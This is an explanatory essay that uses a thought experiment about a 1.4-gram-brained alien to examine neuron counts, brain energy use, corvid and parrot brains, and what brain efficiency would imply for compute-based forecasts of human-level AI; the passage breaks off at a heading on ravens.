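# Could a Much Smaller or More Efficient Brain Match Human Intelligence?

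## What does the small-brained alien ask us to imagine?

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. Nobody knows whether thinking as well as a human requires a brain that large or that much power. Biologists face this question when they compare species, because some animals with small brains behave more cleverly than others with large ones. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) face it too, because some of them base their estimates of the computing power a human-level AI would need on estimates of the human brain's. If the brain uses more computing power than human thought requires, their estimates are too high.

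Suppose an alien with a brain of 1.4 grams, a thousandth the mass of ours, has human-level cognition. It can learn, reason, plan, use language and do science about as well as a capable adult human. Is such a creature possible? If so, should we expect human-level AI sooner?

The definition is based on what the alien can do, not on its brain's physical features. Robert Freitas, a writer on the possible biology of extraterrestrials, favoured this approach in *Xenology* (1979). He argued that definitions based on brain mass or neural complexity may help in comparing the animals of one planet, but that there may be many physical ways of doing the same job. The alien must also be broadly capable, so one that did sums brilliantly but could not plan a journey would not count. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that intelligence is not a single linear quantity, and that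 excellent results on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, do not justify conclusions about other kinds.

A 1.4-gram brain is far below the minimum that the novelist Cambias (2024) suggests for an intelligent alien in science fiction. In *Notes on worldbuilding part 17 aliens*, he puts the low end at 10 to 20 grams, because ravens and parrots do remarkable things with brains of that size. He also caps the brain at a twentieth of body weight, arguing that an animal could not eat fast enough to feed a bigger one. By that rule, an alien with a 1.4-gram brain could weigh as little as 28 grams, about as much as a mouse.

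### The human baseline

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. A typical neuron has a long fibre, the axon, whose branching tips meet other cells at junctions called synapses. A synapse passes signals on, and its strength can change with experience, which is probably how the brain stores much of what it learns. Synapses therefore handle both transmission and storage, as the review *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* points out. In an ordinary computer, the processor and memory are separate.

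The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception, language and planning. Both figures are uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies of the cortex with averages of 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. The total of 86 billion comes from four male brains, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that so small a sample only narrows the average to between 73 and 99 billion. Another study found 61 to 73 billion neurons in five female brains. Roberto Lent, the neuroscientist whose group ran that study, defends the usual total in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). The disagreement hardly matters for the alien, because the disputed range for the total spans less than a factor of two and the thought experiment concerns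 a factor of a thousand.

Synapses are harder to count. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* reports about 100 trillion spines in the human cortex and up to about 30,000 synapses on a single large cortical neuron. Spines are the tiny bumps that hold most of the cortex's excitatory synapses. A thousandth of 100 trillion is 0.1 trillion. A 1.4-gram brain made only of cortex would hold more, about 0.9 trillion synapses at the density of 660 million per cubic millimetre given in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*.

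A human brain shrunk a thousandfold, with nothing else changed, would look much like a mouse brain. The mouse figures here come from *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*.

| | Human | Human brain shrunk a thousandfold | Mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1,400 g | 1.4 g | 0.5 g |
| Neurons | 86 billion | 86 million | 75 million |
| Synapses | about 100 trillion in the cortex | 0.1 to 0.9 trillion | up to about 0.4 trillion |
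| Power | about 20 W | about 0.02 W | about 0.015 W |

Mice do not do science, so the alien's brain cannot simply be a human brain with less of everything.

### Four kinds of efficiency

Perhaps the alien thinks the way a human does, with all 86 billion neurons made smaller and packed more tightly. It would need about 61 million neurons in each milligram, roughly 300 times the density of the densest bird brains, which have up to 200,000 according to Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* (2019). Each neuron would get about 16 cubic micrometres, a cube 2.5 micrometres on a side. Mouse cortex fits roughly one synapse into each cubic micrometre, so each of the alien's neurons would have room for about sixteen ordinary synapses, while a large human neuron has thousands. The synapses would therefore have to shrink too.

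Shrinking the brain would not by itself reduce its energy use. If each neuron used as much energy as ours do, the 1.4-gram brain would still draw 20 watts, while a mouse's entire body uses only 0.2 to 0.6. A mouse-sized alien would need as much food as 30 to 100 mice just to power its brain. So the alien's neurons might use less energy than ours, instead of or in addition to being packed more tightly. Mammals show little sign of such savings. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* finds that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its number of neurons. But learning can reduce the energy needed for a given task. *Learning Shapes the Energy Cost of Neural Tasks* (Xue, Rezayat and colleagues, 2026) measured glucose inside the neurons of behaving mice and found that the same task took significantly less fuel once the animals had learned it. This compares the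 same brain before and after practice, so it leaves open whether one brain design can use less energy than another.

A more radical possibility is that the alien has fewer neurons. Its cells are ordinary, but perhaps 86 million of them do the work of our 86 billion because of how they connect and learn. Computer scientists call this algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much ability a method yields from a given amount of computation. It is separate from the energy efficiency of the parts. *Brain Efficiency*, a long online essay on the brain's physical limits, estimates that the brain's wiring uses at most about ten times the minimum energy needed for signalling, given its current layout. Whether a better layout exists is a question about circuits and algorithms, which the estimate does not address.

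Neurons also vary between species. Those in the upper layers of the human cortex have larger branching trees and more synapses than their rodent counterparts, so a brain could need fewer neurons if each one were bigger. This could help the alien only to a limited extent. Even if its brain were made entirely of cortex, with about 10,000 synapses for each of its 86 million neurons, it would have only around a hundredth as many synapses as the human cortex.

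Finally, the alien might need less experience to learn. A human takes two or three decades to become a capable adult, and another creature might take a month. A small brain doesn't imply faster learning, and a 1.4-gram brain could just as well need a longer childhood than ours. Faster learning belongs on the list because people who compare brains with AI systems often call a fast learner "efficient" without saying that they now mean how much experience it needs, rather than how big its brain is.

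The alien's brain could also combine these, with neurons packed ten times as densely as ours but only a hundredth as many of them. We could not tell from the brain's weight alone which arrangement it had.

### The sentience quotient

Freitas proposed a single scale for comparisons of this sort. In Freitas (1984), *Xenopsychology*, the "sentience quotient", or SQ, ranks minds by the information they process per unit of brain mass:

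SQ = log₁₀(I / M)

Here I is the number of bits the brain processes each second and M is its mass in kilograms. The scale is logarithmic, so each extra point means ten times as many bits per second per kilogram. Freitas assumed that a neuron weighs about 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms and processes 1,000 to 3,000 bits a second, which puts humans at about +13. The floor is −70, for an imaginary brain with the mass of the universe that takes the age of the universe to process one bit. The ceiling is +50, based on physicist Hans Bremermann's argument that quantum mechanics limits how fast a kilogram of anything can process information. A Venus flytrap scores about +1, and the Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s, about +9.

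Bees score close to humans on SQ, which is a reason to distrust the measure. A ratio of processing speed (I) to mass (M) ignores the brain's size and how well it uses its bits. Freitas conceded that a very small or badly designed brain with a high SQ "could still be very stupid". If the small-brained alien packs human neurons a thousand times more tightly, M falls a thousandfold, I stays the same, and the score rises to +16. If it instead does the same thinking with a thousandth of the neurons, I and M fall together and it scores +13, level with humans and bees. Smaller parts therefore raise the alien's score, but a better design, which is the more interesting achievement, does not.

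### What a forecaster would learn

Forecasters count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of operations each second. They need two totals. Running compute is the computation per second that a finished mind or model needs in order to think. Training compute is all the computation that went into producing it through learning. For a brain, a rough link between the two is:

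training compute ≈ running compute × time spent learning

The energy needed to train a system is easy to confuse with the power needed to run it. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* compares the energy for training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with the power a brain draws while it runs. It puts the first at more than 1,000 megawatt-hours and the second at 20 watts. Over thirty years of growing up and learning, 20 watts adds up to about 5 megawatt-hours. That is still about 200 times less than GPT-3's training used, though it leaves out the energy used in the brain's evolution.

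The best-known forecast built on the link is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. It used "biological anchors", which are quantities from biology used to estimate how much computation advanced AI will need. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts that the report gave a 50% chance of "transformative AI" by 2052, and that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the method and expected AI earlier. One anchor was the computation a brain does in a human lifetime. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* explains that Cotra multiplied about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain by thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, and got 10²⁴ FLOP. She gave this anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast, but it is useful for showing what each version of the alien would change. In the table, the alien has one kind of thousandfold advantage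 at a time, and computation is assumed to fall in proportion to the number of neurons.

| The alien's advantage | Running compute (FLOP/s) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| None (a human) | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Tighter packing | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Less energy per neuron | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Fewer neurons | 10¹² | 10²¹ |
| Less experience | 10¹⁵ | 10²¹ |

An alien with more tightly packed neurons would interest chip designers but wouldn't change the forecast, because data centres can be built as large as needed. Neurons that used less energy would matter for electricity costs, but would affect the forecast date only if power is what holds AI back. If the alien had fewer neurons, human-level AI would take less computing to train and could run on much more modest machines. If it needed less experience, under twelve days of learning instead of thirty years, training would take less computing,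 but running the finished AI would take as big a computer as before.

### From the alien to AI

Written out, the argument that the alien should bring forecasts forward goes like this:

1. An alien with a 1.4-gram brain and human-level cognition is possible.
2. If it is possible, then human-level cognition can take far less computation than the human brain performs.
3. Some forecasts of human-level AI assume that it will take about as much computation as the human brain performs.
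4. AI developers will find a design nearly as economical as the alien's before computers reach the level that those forecasts call for.
5. So human-level AI will arrive sooner than those forecasts say.

The possibility of a small-brained alien with human intelligence implies that such intelligence could take less computation only if the alien has fewer neurons, not just smaller or more energy-efficient parts. The bigger gap is between a design being possible and engineers discovering it. The argument involves three separate claims: that an efficient mind could exist, that evolution could reach it, and that engineers could find it soon.

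Anything evolution can produce is possible, but it may be unable to produce many other possible designs, because it works through small changes and each one has to leave a creature that survives. Engineers don't have that restriction. They can borrow, start again, and build things that could never feed themselves. But they still have to come up with the design, and they can know that a good one exists without knowing where to look or how long the search will take.

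Engineers don't have to match the alien to build human-level AI. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues that evolution tends to produce complex, efficient things even where a simple, wasteful design would serve human purposes nearly as well. He concludes that the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence that advanced AI will be hard to build. If he is right, human-level AI could come soon even if the 1.4-gram alien is impossible.

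Actually meeting the alien would prove the first premise and show that some process can produce such a mind, whether evolution or engineering by the aliens themselves. Biologists could then count its neurons and find out which kind of efficiency it had. The human brain already serves as an existence proof for more modest claims. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes uses it as one for a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that AI researchers have yet to discover. The human brain does prove that 1.4 kilograms and 20 watts are enough for human thought, but it doesn't show whether 1.4 grams would be enough.

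Imagining the alien is much weaker evidence, and Bayes' rule shows why. The rule gives the odds on a hypothesis after some new evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

A single confirmed meeting with such an alien would settle the argument, because nobody could meet one if it were impossible. Imagining one does not change the odds that it is possible, because a person can imagine it equally well either way. The alien is easy to picture because the picture includes a small head and clever behaviour but not how the brain inside would produce that behaviour. A circuit diagram of the 1.4-gram brain, detailed enough for an engineer to check, would be evidence. Nobody has one, so the case for or against the alien has to rest on the brains and machines that exist.

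## Do species with bigger brains or more neurons think better?

Whales and elephants have the largest brains on Earth. A sperm whale's brain weighs almost 8 kilograms and an African elephant's about 4.6, compared with roughly 1.4 for a human's. Neither animal does science, so brain mass alone does not correctly rank species by intelligence.

Perhaps a bigger body simply takes more brain to run, in which case we should compare brains with bodies. Dividing one mass by the other puts shrews on top, as Slate Star Codex points out. The psychologist Harry Jerison tried something subtler, the encephalization quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the brain of a typical mammal of the same weight. In grams:

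EQ = brain mass ÷ (0.12 × body mass^(2/3))

A 65-kilogram mammal would be expected to have a brain of about 194 grams. A person of that weight with a 1,400-gram brain has 7.2 times the expected mass, which gives humans an encephalization quotient (EQ) of 7.2, the highest of any species. A five-tonne elephant scores only 1.3. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) note that walruses, camels and squirrels score about the same, which is hard to reconcile with how elephants behave. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* reports that capuchin monkeys have a higher EQ than gorillas, although gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

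EQ is an odd measure because the small-brained alien's score would change with its body size even if its thinking stayed the same. With a 1.4-gram brain in a 28-gram body, it would have an EQ of 1.3, the same as an elephant's. To match a human's EQ, it would have to weigh about 2.1 grams in total, most of it brain.

A bigger body also doesn't seem to need many more neurons to run it. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, found about 88 million neurons outside the whale's cortex and cerebellum, in the regions that carry many of the signals between brain and body. Humans have about 700 million there. The whale's lack of legs may explain part of the difference, but an elephant has four legs and a trunk, and it has about as many neurons in these regions as a human.

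### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

For decades, researchers estimated the number of neurons in a brain by cutting it into thin slices, counting the cells in small sampled areas and scaling up the counts. In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a quicker method, the isotropic fractionator, which breaks the brain down into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei.

To count the neurons in a brain, a researcher hardens it in preservative, cuts it into regions and grinds each one in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. The researcher shakes the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, so that small samples are representative. After staining the DNA to make the nuclei glow, the researcher counts them in several samples under a microscope and multiplies the average count per millilitre by the total volume. An antibody called NeuN, which sticks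 to the nuclei of neurons, then shows what share of the cells are neurons. If 100 millilitres of liquid holds a million nuclei per millilitre and 40% of them take up the antibody, the region had 40 million neurons.

The method assumes that every cell ends up in the liquid and has exactly one nucleus, as *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons Across but Not Within* explains. Some neurons don't take up the antibody, but too few to affect the totals, according to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain*. Grinding also destroys every synapse, so the count doesn't show how the neurons were connected.

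Herculano-Houzel's counts revealed that mammals don't all build large brains in the same way. As rodent brains get bigger, their neurons get bigger too, and fewer fit into each milligram. Primates mostly avoid this thinning. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, neuron density falls with brain mass to the power −0.367 in rodents but only −0.123 in primates. Multiplying density by mass gives the number of neurons:

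- rodents: neurons ∝ brain mass^0.633
- primates: neurons ∝ brain mass^0.877

Among rodent species, a brain ten times heavier has about 4.3 times as many neurons. Among primates, it has about 7.5 times as many. At the rodent rate, a mouse brain scaled up to the weight of a human brain would have about 13 billion neurons, and one scaled up to our 86 billion neurons would weigh around 30 kilograms.

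The primate advantage mostly disappears in small brains, however, so building the alien's brain like a primate's would hardly help it. A 1.4-gram brain would have about 190 million neurons under the primate rule, scaled down from a human brain, and about 150 million under the rodent rule.

The table gives the masses and neuron counts for five species. All the counts were measured except the chimpanzee's total, which is calculated from the primate rule.

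| | Brain mass | Neurons in whole brain | Neurons in cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 71 million | 13 million |
| Macaque | 87 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | about 28 billion | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | 1,509 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |

### The elephant's cerebellum

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The cerebellum normally holds most of a mammal's neurons. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla include a highly folded* reports that, in the hoofed mammals it covers, the cerebellum has 82% of the neurons in 11% of the brain's mass. The elephant has about 45 cerebellar neurons for each cortical one, compared with about four in most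 mammals. Its cortex is twice as heavy as ours but has only a third as many neurons.

Counting cortical neurons therefore puts humans first, followed by chimpanzees, elephants, macaques and mice, which is close to the order most people would guess. This result is suspicious, because Herculano-Houzel had earlier proposed counting the cortex and cerebellum together. Elephants rank far above humans on that measure, so dropping the cerebellum after the fact saved the idea that species with more neurons think better.

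Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that the elephant's extra cerebellar neurons control its trunk or process infrasound, calls too low for people to hear. Nobody has traced the connections that would confirm this, and they also accept that the cerebellum contributes to cognition. Energy use gives some independent reason to treat cerebellar and cortical neurons differently. An average cerebellar neuron uses about a seventeenth as much glucose as a cortical one. Most of a neuron's energy goes on signalling through synapses, so a cerebellar neuron probably does less.

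Averaged over the whole brain, energy use per neuron varies little between species. In her 2011 study, Herculano-Houzel took published measurements of glucose use per gram of brain in awake mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans, multiplied each by the brain's mass, and divided by its number of neurons. Glucose use per neuron differed by only about 40% between the lowest species, the macaque, and the highest, the squirrel, although the human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse's. At that rate, a brain needs 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, so one with 100 billion neurons needs 600.

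The idea of a fixed energy budget per neuron rests on only six species and looks less secure than it did in 2011. Within a single brain, larger neurons receive more energy than smaller ones. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, a team that includes Herculano-Houzel, now leave open whether energy use per neuron differs between species.

### Does the pilot whale have twice our neurons?

The biggest challenge to the cortical-neuron account came from a study of long-finned pilot whales. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) used the older slicing method on the brains of ten whales killed in a local hunt in the Faroe Islands. It estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons, about twice the human number, in the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex. The paper concluded that the number of cortical neurons cannot explain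 why humans are cleverer than whales.

In September 2025, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved half of a minke whale's brain to count its neurons. They divided the cortex of that half into 148 blocks, counted the neurons in each and doubled the total, which gave 3.2 billion cortical neurons for the whole brain. An earlier study that used brain slices had reported 12.8 billion for the same species.

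They attribute the gap to sparse sampling, and calculate that a pilot whale should have about 3 billion cortical neurons, based on its brain mass and the counts in hoofed mammals, its closest relatives on land. The earlier minke study had counted at most 215 neurons in each brain, from 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 per pilot whale, so each neuron they counted stood for almost 200 million in the whale.

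Thin sampling alone, however, should not make the estimates for all ten pilot whales ten times too high. Counting 198 randomly sampled neurons gives a random error of about 7%, and the ten estimates ranged only from 29 to 46 billion. There would also have to be a consistent mistake, such as sampling the densest layers too often or mistaking other cells for neurons.

The minke team also notes that the two methods roughly agree on the number of other cells in the whale's brain, which suggests that dissolving the tissue didn't destroy many cells. But this agreement doesn't rule out mislabelling. The cortex had about 133 billion other cells, so if the antibody had missed 10 billion neurons, counting them as other cells would have raised that total by less than a tenth.

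The lower count is still more likely to be right. The two methods have given matching results when researchers carefully used both on the same tissue, and 3.2 billion is close to the 3.4 billion that the scaling rule for non-primates predicts. But the team had only one minke whale, and minkes are baleen whales, while pilot whales belong to the dolphin family. Counting the neurons in a dissolved pilot whale brain would be a much better test.

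If the low counts hold for dolphins too, dolphins have more cortical neurons than monkeys but fewer than great apes. Pepperberg (2020), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, describes dolphins that could follow new five-part instructions, such as taking the right-hand hoop to the top frisbee. But Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues see no solid behavioural evidence that whales and dolphins match the great apes, which is consistent with the low counts. There is also no good evidence that pilot whales outthink people, which the 37 billion figure would imply if more neurons always meant better thinking.

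### One pair of tests for 36 species

Most of these comparisons rely on loose impressions of how clever each animal is. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues tried to improve on this by giving the same two tests to 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of “self-control”* describes both. In the "A-not-B" test, an animal learned that food was always in one place, then watched someone move it to another. It failed if it searched the old place. In the cylinder test, the animal learned to get food from an opaque tube by reaching around to the open end. The researchers then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal failed if it reached straight for the food and hit the wall.

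Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best. The size of a species' social groups did not predict them well, which counts against the theory that social life drove the evolution of self-control. The result is weaker evidence for big brains than it looks, because the tests cover a narrow skill. Not bumping into a transparent tube is very different from planning a journey, or even from turning down a small reward now for a larger one later.

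The sample also consisted mostly of primates and other mammals. *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) recounts that when another team tested more birds, those with larger brains did better than other birds but also matched primates with much larger brains.

Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, reexamined the original data from MacLean's team, who had not checked whether the animals scored better than chance. On the A-not-B test, only monkeys and apes did. If the other animals were guessing, differences among their scores can't show much about their brains. The apparent trend on that test may largely come from monkeys and apes scoring higher than the other animals.

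They also examined five "inhibition" tests that another team had given to primates. The scores fell into two clusters, so the tests do not all measure a single ability called self-control. MacLean's experiment is still valuable because so many species faced the same tasks. It supports a link between brain size and one kind of restraint, mainly in primates, but provides little evidence about intelligence in general.

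### Why should more neurons help?

Even a perfect correlation between neuron count and intelligence would not explain why more neurons help. The blogger Scott Alexander considered possible reasons in *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). A bigger brain can remember more, but memory alone does not seem to explain performance on many IQ questions, which involve finding the rule behind a set of shapes and require few facts. Alexander notes that someone who practises thousands of these puzzles will still lose to a genius who has seen far fewer.

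His preferred answer is that brains have more concepts to represent than neurons to represent them, so each neuron has to help represent several concepts. Researchers who study artificial neural networks call this superposition. The overlap saves space but makes the concepts interfere with each other. With more neurons, the concepts overlap less, and a person might be able to hold a problem clearly in mind for longer while trying out solutions.

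A friend of Alexander's adds an argument from mathematics. A network of neurons can approximate a complicated pattern the way short straight lines approximate a curve. More lines fit better, and doubling their number cuts the worst error on a smooth curve to about a quarter. A network with too few parts can't represent the right answer. One with barely enough has to find a nearly unique arrangement, and what it learns for one problem may spoil its solution to another. A network with more parts than it needs has many arrangements that work, so learning is more likely to find one.

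Alexander offers these ideas as conjectures, and they have different consequences for the alien. If neurons matter because they store things, a small brain has a hard limit on what it can know. If spare neurons mainly make learning easier, a brain with 86 million neurons might be able to hold an adult's skills but struggle to learn them from experience, so the alien might need to be born with much of its knowledge.

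### What a neuron count leaves out

Researchers have no agreed test of intelligence that works for both a whale and a mouse. In 1987 the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that non-human species don't differ in intelligence, and that apparent differences come from how well each test suits the animal's senses, body and motivation. Pepperberg disagrees, because species perform differently on tasks that require them to choose between several sets of rules. But her work with a grey parrot called Alex shows how much results depend on the method.

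Pigeons trained to pick the lighter of two greys tend to learn to pick a particular grey rather than whichever is lighter. Alex, a parrot, had learned English labels, so Pepperberg could show him two objects and ask for the colour of the bigger or smaller one. He answered correctly for objects he had never seen, and said "none" when they were the same size. She thinks the labels probably let him display an understanding he already had. If so, a bird with the same understanding but no vocabulary would have scored worse, and researchers could have wrongly attributed its lower score to its neuron count.

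Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans all have large brains partly because they inherited them from a shared ancestor, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. They also share hands, long childhoods and complicated social lives, any of which might help on a test. Adding more monkey species to the comparison would not fix these problems. It would be more useful to test species whose neuron counts are unusual for their group. Raccoons have about twice as many neurons as their brain size predicts, and the one brown bear whose brain researchers have dissolved to count its neurons had only about a quarter of the expected number in its cortex. If neurons matter more than mass, raccoons should do better on cognitive tests than their brain size predicts, and bears should do worse.

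Other critics doubt that the cortex is a general-purpose computer. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) objects to treating it as an "onboard computer" that is separate from sensing and moving and whose power is set by its size or number of neurons. A species might have a large cortex because it sees well, and be no better at planning.

A more practical objection comes from a dispute about the intelligence of extinct animals. Herculano-Houzel has argued that species with similar numbers of forebrain neurons should have similar cognitive abilities. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) replies that the correlation between neuron counts and cognitive ability is too noisy to support that inference, especially for distantly related species whose brains are organised differently. The paper accepts that neuron counts matter, but argues that they are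 too weak as evidence to establish what a particular animal could do. That seems right, given how badly the available tests measure intelligence.

Neurons also differ between species. Neurons in the minke whale's cortex have shorter branches and fewer spines than those in a giraffe's, so each one probably receives fewer inputs. Whale neurons may also spend much of their energy keeping the brain warm in cold water. A billion of them might therefore contribute less to thinking than a billion monkey neurons.

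The distance between neurons also matters. In a review quoted by Slate Star Codex, the neuroscientists Ursula Dicke and Gerhard Roth find that the best match with mammalian intelligence combines the number of cortical neurons with their packing density, the distance between them and the speed of their axons. Elephants and whales do badly on the last three. The alien could do well on them, because a brain with a thousandth of our volume is a tenth as wide. If its axons were as fast as ours, a signal would cross its brain in a tenth of the time.

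## How do crows and parrots manage with such small brains?

Crows and parrots have brains of 10 to 20 grams, while chimpanzee brains weigh about 400 grams. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022), the birds can nonetheless think about as well as chimpanzees. If that is right, one brain can be at least twenty times lighter than another and perform similarly. The birds might manage this by packing their neurons more tightly, by using less energy per neuron, or by needing fewer neurons for the same thinking. Only the last would suggest that human-level cognition takes less computation than our brains perform.

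### Twice the neurons per gram

Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016), in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, dissolved bird brains and counted the cell nuclei, as Herculano-Houzel had done with mammals. Parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, had on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. The team examined 28 species. Lewis, in *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons*, gives a range of 227 million to 3.14 billion neurons for parrots and 136 million to 2.17 billion for songbirds. (Lewis describes these as forebrain counts, but the highest one matches the total for a macaw's whole brain.)

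The table pairs two parrots with two monkeys that have nearly the same number of neurons. The masses and counts come from *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) by AI Impacts, a group that mostly works on forecasting AI.

| | Brain mass | Neurons | Neurons per milligram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 20.7 g | 3.1 billion | 150,000 |
| Squirrel monkey | 30.2 g | 3.2 billion | 106,000 |
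| Grey parrot | 8.8 g | 1.6 billion | 182,000 |
| Owl monkey | 15.7 g | 1.5 billion | 96,000 |

These figures come from one or two animals per species, so the exact ratios are uncertain. The macaw's figure is only about 1.4 times the squirrel monkey's, while the grey parrot's is nearly twice the owl monkey's.

A mouse's brain has about as many neurons per gram as a grey parrot's. Parrots are unusual because they keep that density in a brain twenty or more times heavier, whereas in mammals neuron density falls as brains grow. The alien's brain is not much bigger than a mouse's, so it would gain only modestly from parrot-like density. At the grey parrot's density, a 1.4-gram brain would hold about 255 million neurons, compared with 150 to 190 million under the mammal rules. Some smaller birds have denser brains, but even twice the grey parrot's density would give the alien only about half a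 billion neurons.

Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which performs many of the functions of the cortex in mammals. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* compares the number of neurons in the pallium and the cerebellum, using the 2016 counts. Parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, while songbirds have 0.98, other birds 0.7 and mammals 0.26. If the macaw has the typical parrot ratio and few neurons anywhere else, its pallium holds about 1.9 billion. That is slightly more than the 1.7 billion in a macaque's cortex, though the macaque's brain is four times as heavy.

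A mammal's neocortex has six layers, while a bird's pallium mostly consists of clusters of neurons. The *NSF Workshop Report* points out that sensory parts of the bird pallium do have layers and columns, so the circuits may be more alike than the overall layout suggests.

### The ostrich problem

The ostrich has the largest brain of any bird, but nobody has found it to be especially clever. In *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species* (2022), Ströckens, Neves and colleagues compared its brain with those of three species of corvid, the crow family. They dissected one half of the forebrain in four birds of each species and counted the neurons in each region.

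Half an ostrich's forebrain weighed 8.2 grams, over three times as much as half a crow's or rook's. It had about 228 million neurons, compared with 353 million in the same half of a hooded crow's forebrain, 410 million in a carrion crow's and 483 million in a rook's. The corvids had 137,000 to 201,000 neurons per milligram, and the ostrich had 27,700.

Neuron counts for the whole pallium only partly support the idea that neuron number matters more than brain mass. The rook had significantly more neurons there than the ostrich, but the two crows did not. The corvids' advantage was larger in the mesopallium and nidopallium, two regions that mostly combine information rather than receive it directly from the senses. In the mesopallium, the corvids had 81 to 116 million neurons per side and the ostrich had 41 million. Ströckens and colleagues had predicted, before seeing the results, that neurons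 in these regions would matter most. But they did not test the birds' behaviour, and researchers have studied ostrich cognition far less than crow cognition.

*Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a broader survey of birds in the wild, which found that species with more neurons in the pallium innovated more. The survey counted published reports of birds eating new foods or finding new ways to get food, and adjusted for how much researchers had studied each species. Species with more tightly packed neurons innovated less, probably because the densest brains tend to be small and have few neurons in total. Tight packing therefore seems to help a bird by making room for more neurons, and there is no sign that it helps by itself.

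### A third of the fuel

In mammals, each neuron seems to use roughly the same amount of energy. If the same were true of birds, a bird brain with twice as many neurons per gram would need about twice as much energy per gram. Von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) tested this in pigeons in *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*.

The researchers injected ten birds with a slightly radioactive molecule that resembles glucose. Brain cells take it up much as they take up glucose, so a scanner can track the radioactivity to show where the brain is using fuel. Scientific American's *Pigeon Neurons Use Much Less Energy Than Those of Mammals* explains that the researchers combined the scans with blood samples to work out how much glucose each gram of brain consumed. To get the amount per neuron, they divided that figure by the number of neurons per gram, which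 they took from the 2016 counts rather than from the birds they had scanned.

Neuroscience News' *Bird Neurons Use Three Times Less Glucose Than Mammalian Neurons* gives the results for awake pigeons:

- 27.29 micromoles of glucose per 100 grams of brain per minute
- 1.86 × 10⁻⁹ micromoles per neuron per minute

The second figure is about a third of the average for a mammal's neuron. Together, the figures imply about 147 million neurons per gram, compared with about 61 million per gram in a human brain.

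A gram of pigeon brain uses about as much energy as a gram of human brain, however. Burning a mole of glucose releases about 2.8 million joules, so the pigeon's brain uses about 13 milliwatts per gram. A human brain that weighs 1,400 grams and draws 20 watts uses about 14. The pigeon's brain has more neurons per gram, so each neuron uses less energy. Herculano-Houzel, who worked on the 2016 counts but not on the pigeon study, told Scientific American that the lower energy use per neuron was "exactly the math you'd expect" from the difference in density.

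Von Eugen thinks the difference in energy use is too large for smaller cells to be the only cause. She suggests that birds' higher body temperature might let their neurons work faster, or that the layout of their brains might make it easier for neurons to exchange signals. Nobody has tested these explanations yet. Güntürkün, who led the research group, suspects that unidentified factors are also involved.

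The bigger uncertainty is how much processing each neuron does with the glucose it uses. Von Eugen describes bird neurons as cells that use little energy but have "advanced processing capacity", but the experiment measured only glucose use. A neuron could use less glucose because it does the same work more efficiently or because it does less work. Herculano-Houzel suggests that birds may have adapted to a limited energy supply, without any special pressure for advanced thinking. The experiment also used pigeons, and the energy saving might be larger or smaller in crows and parrots.

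### Do ravens really match apes?

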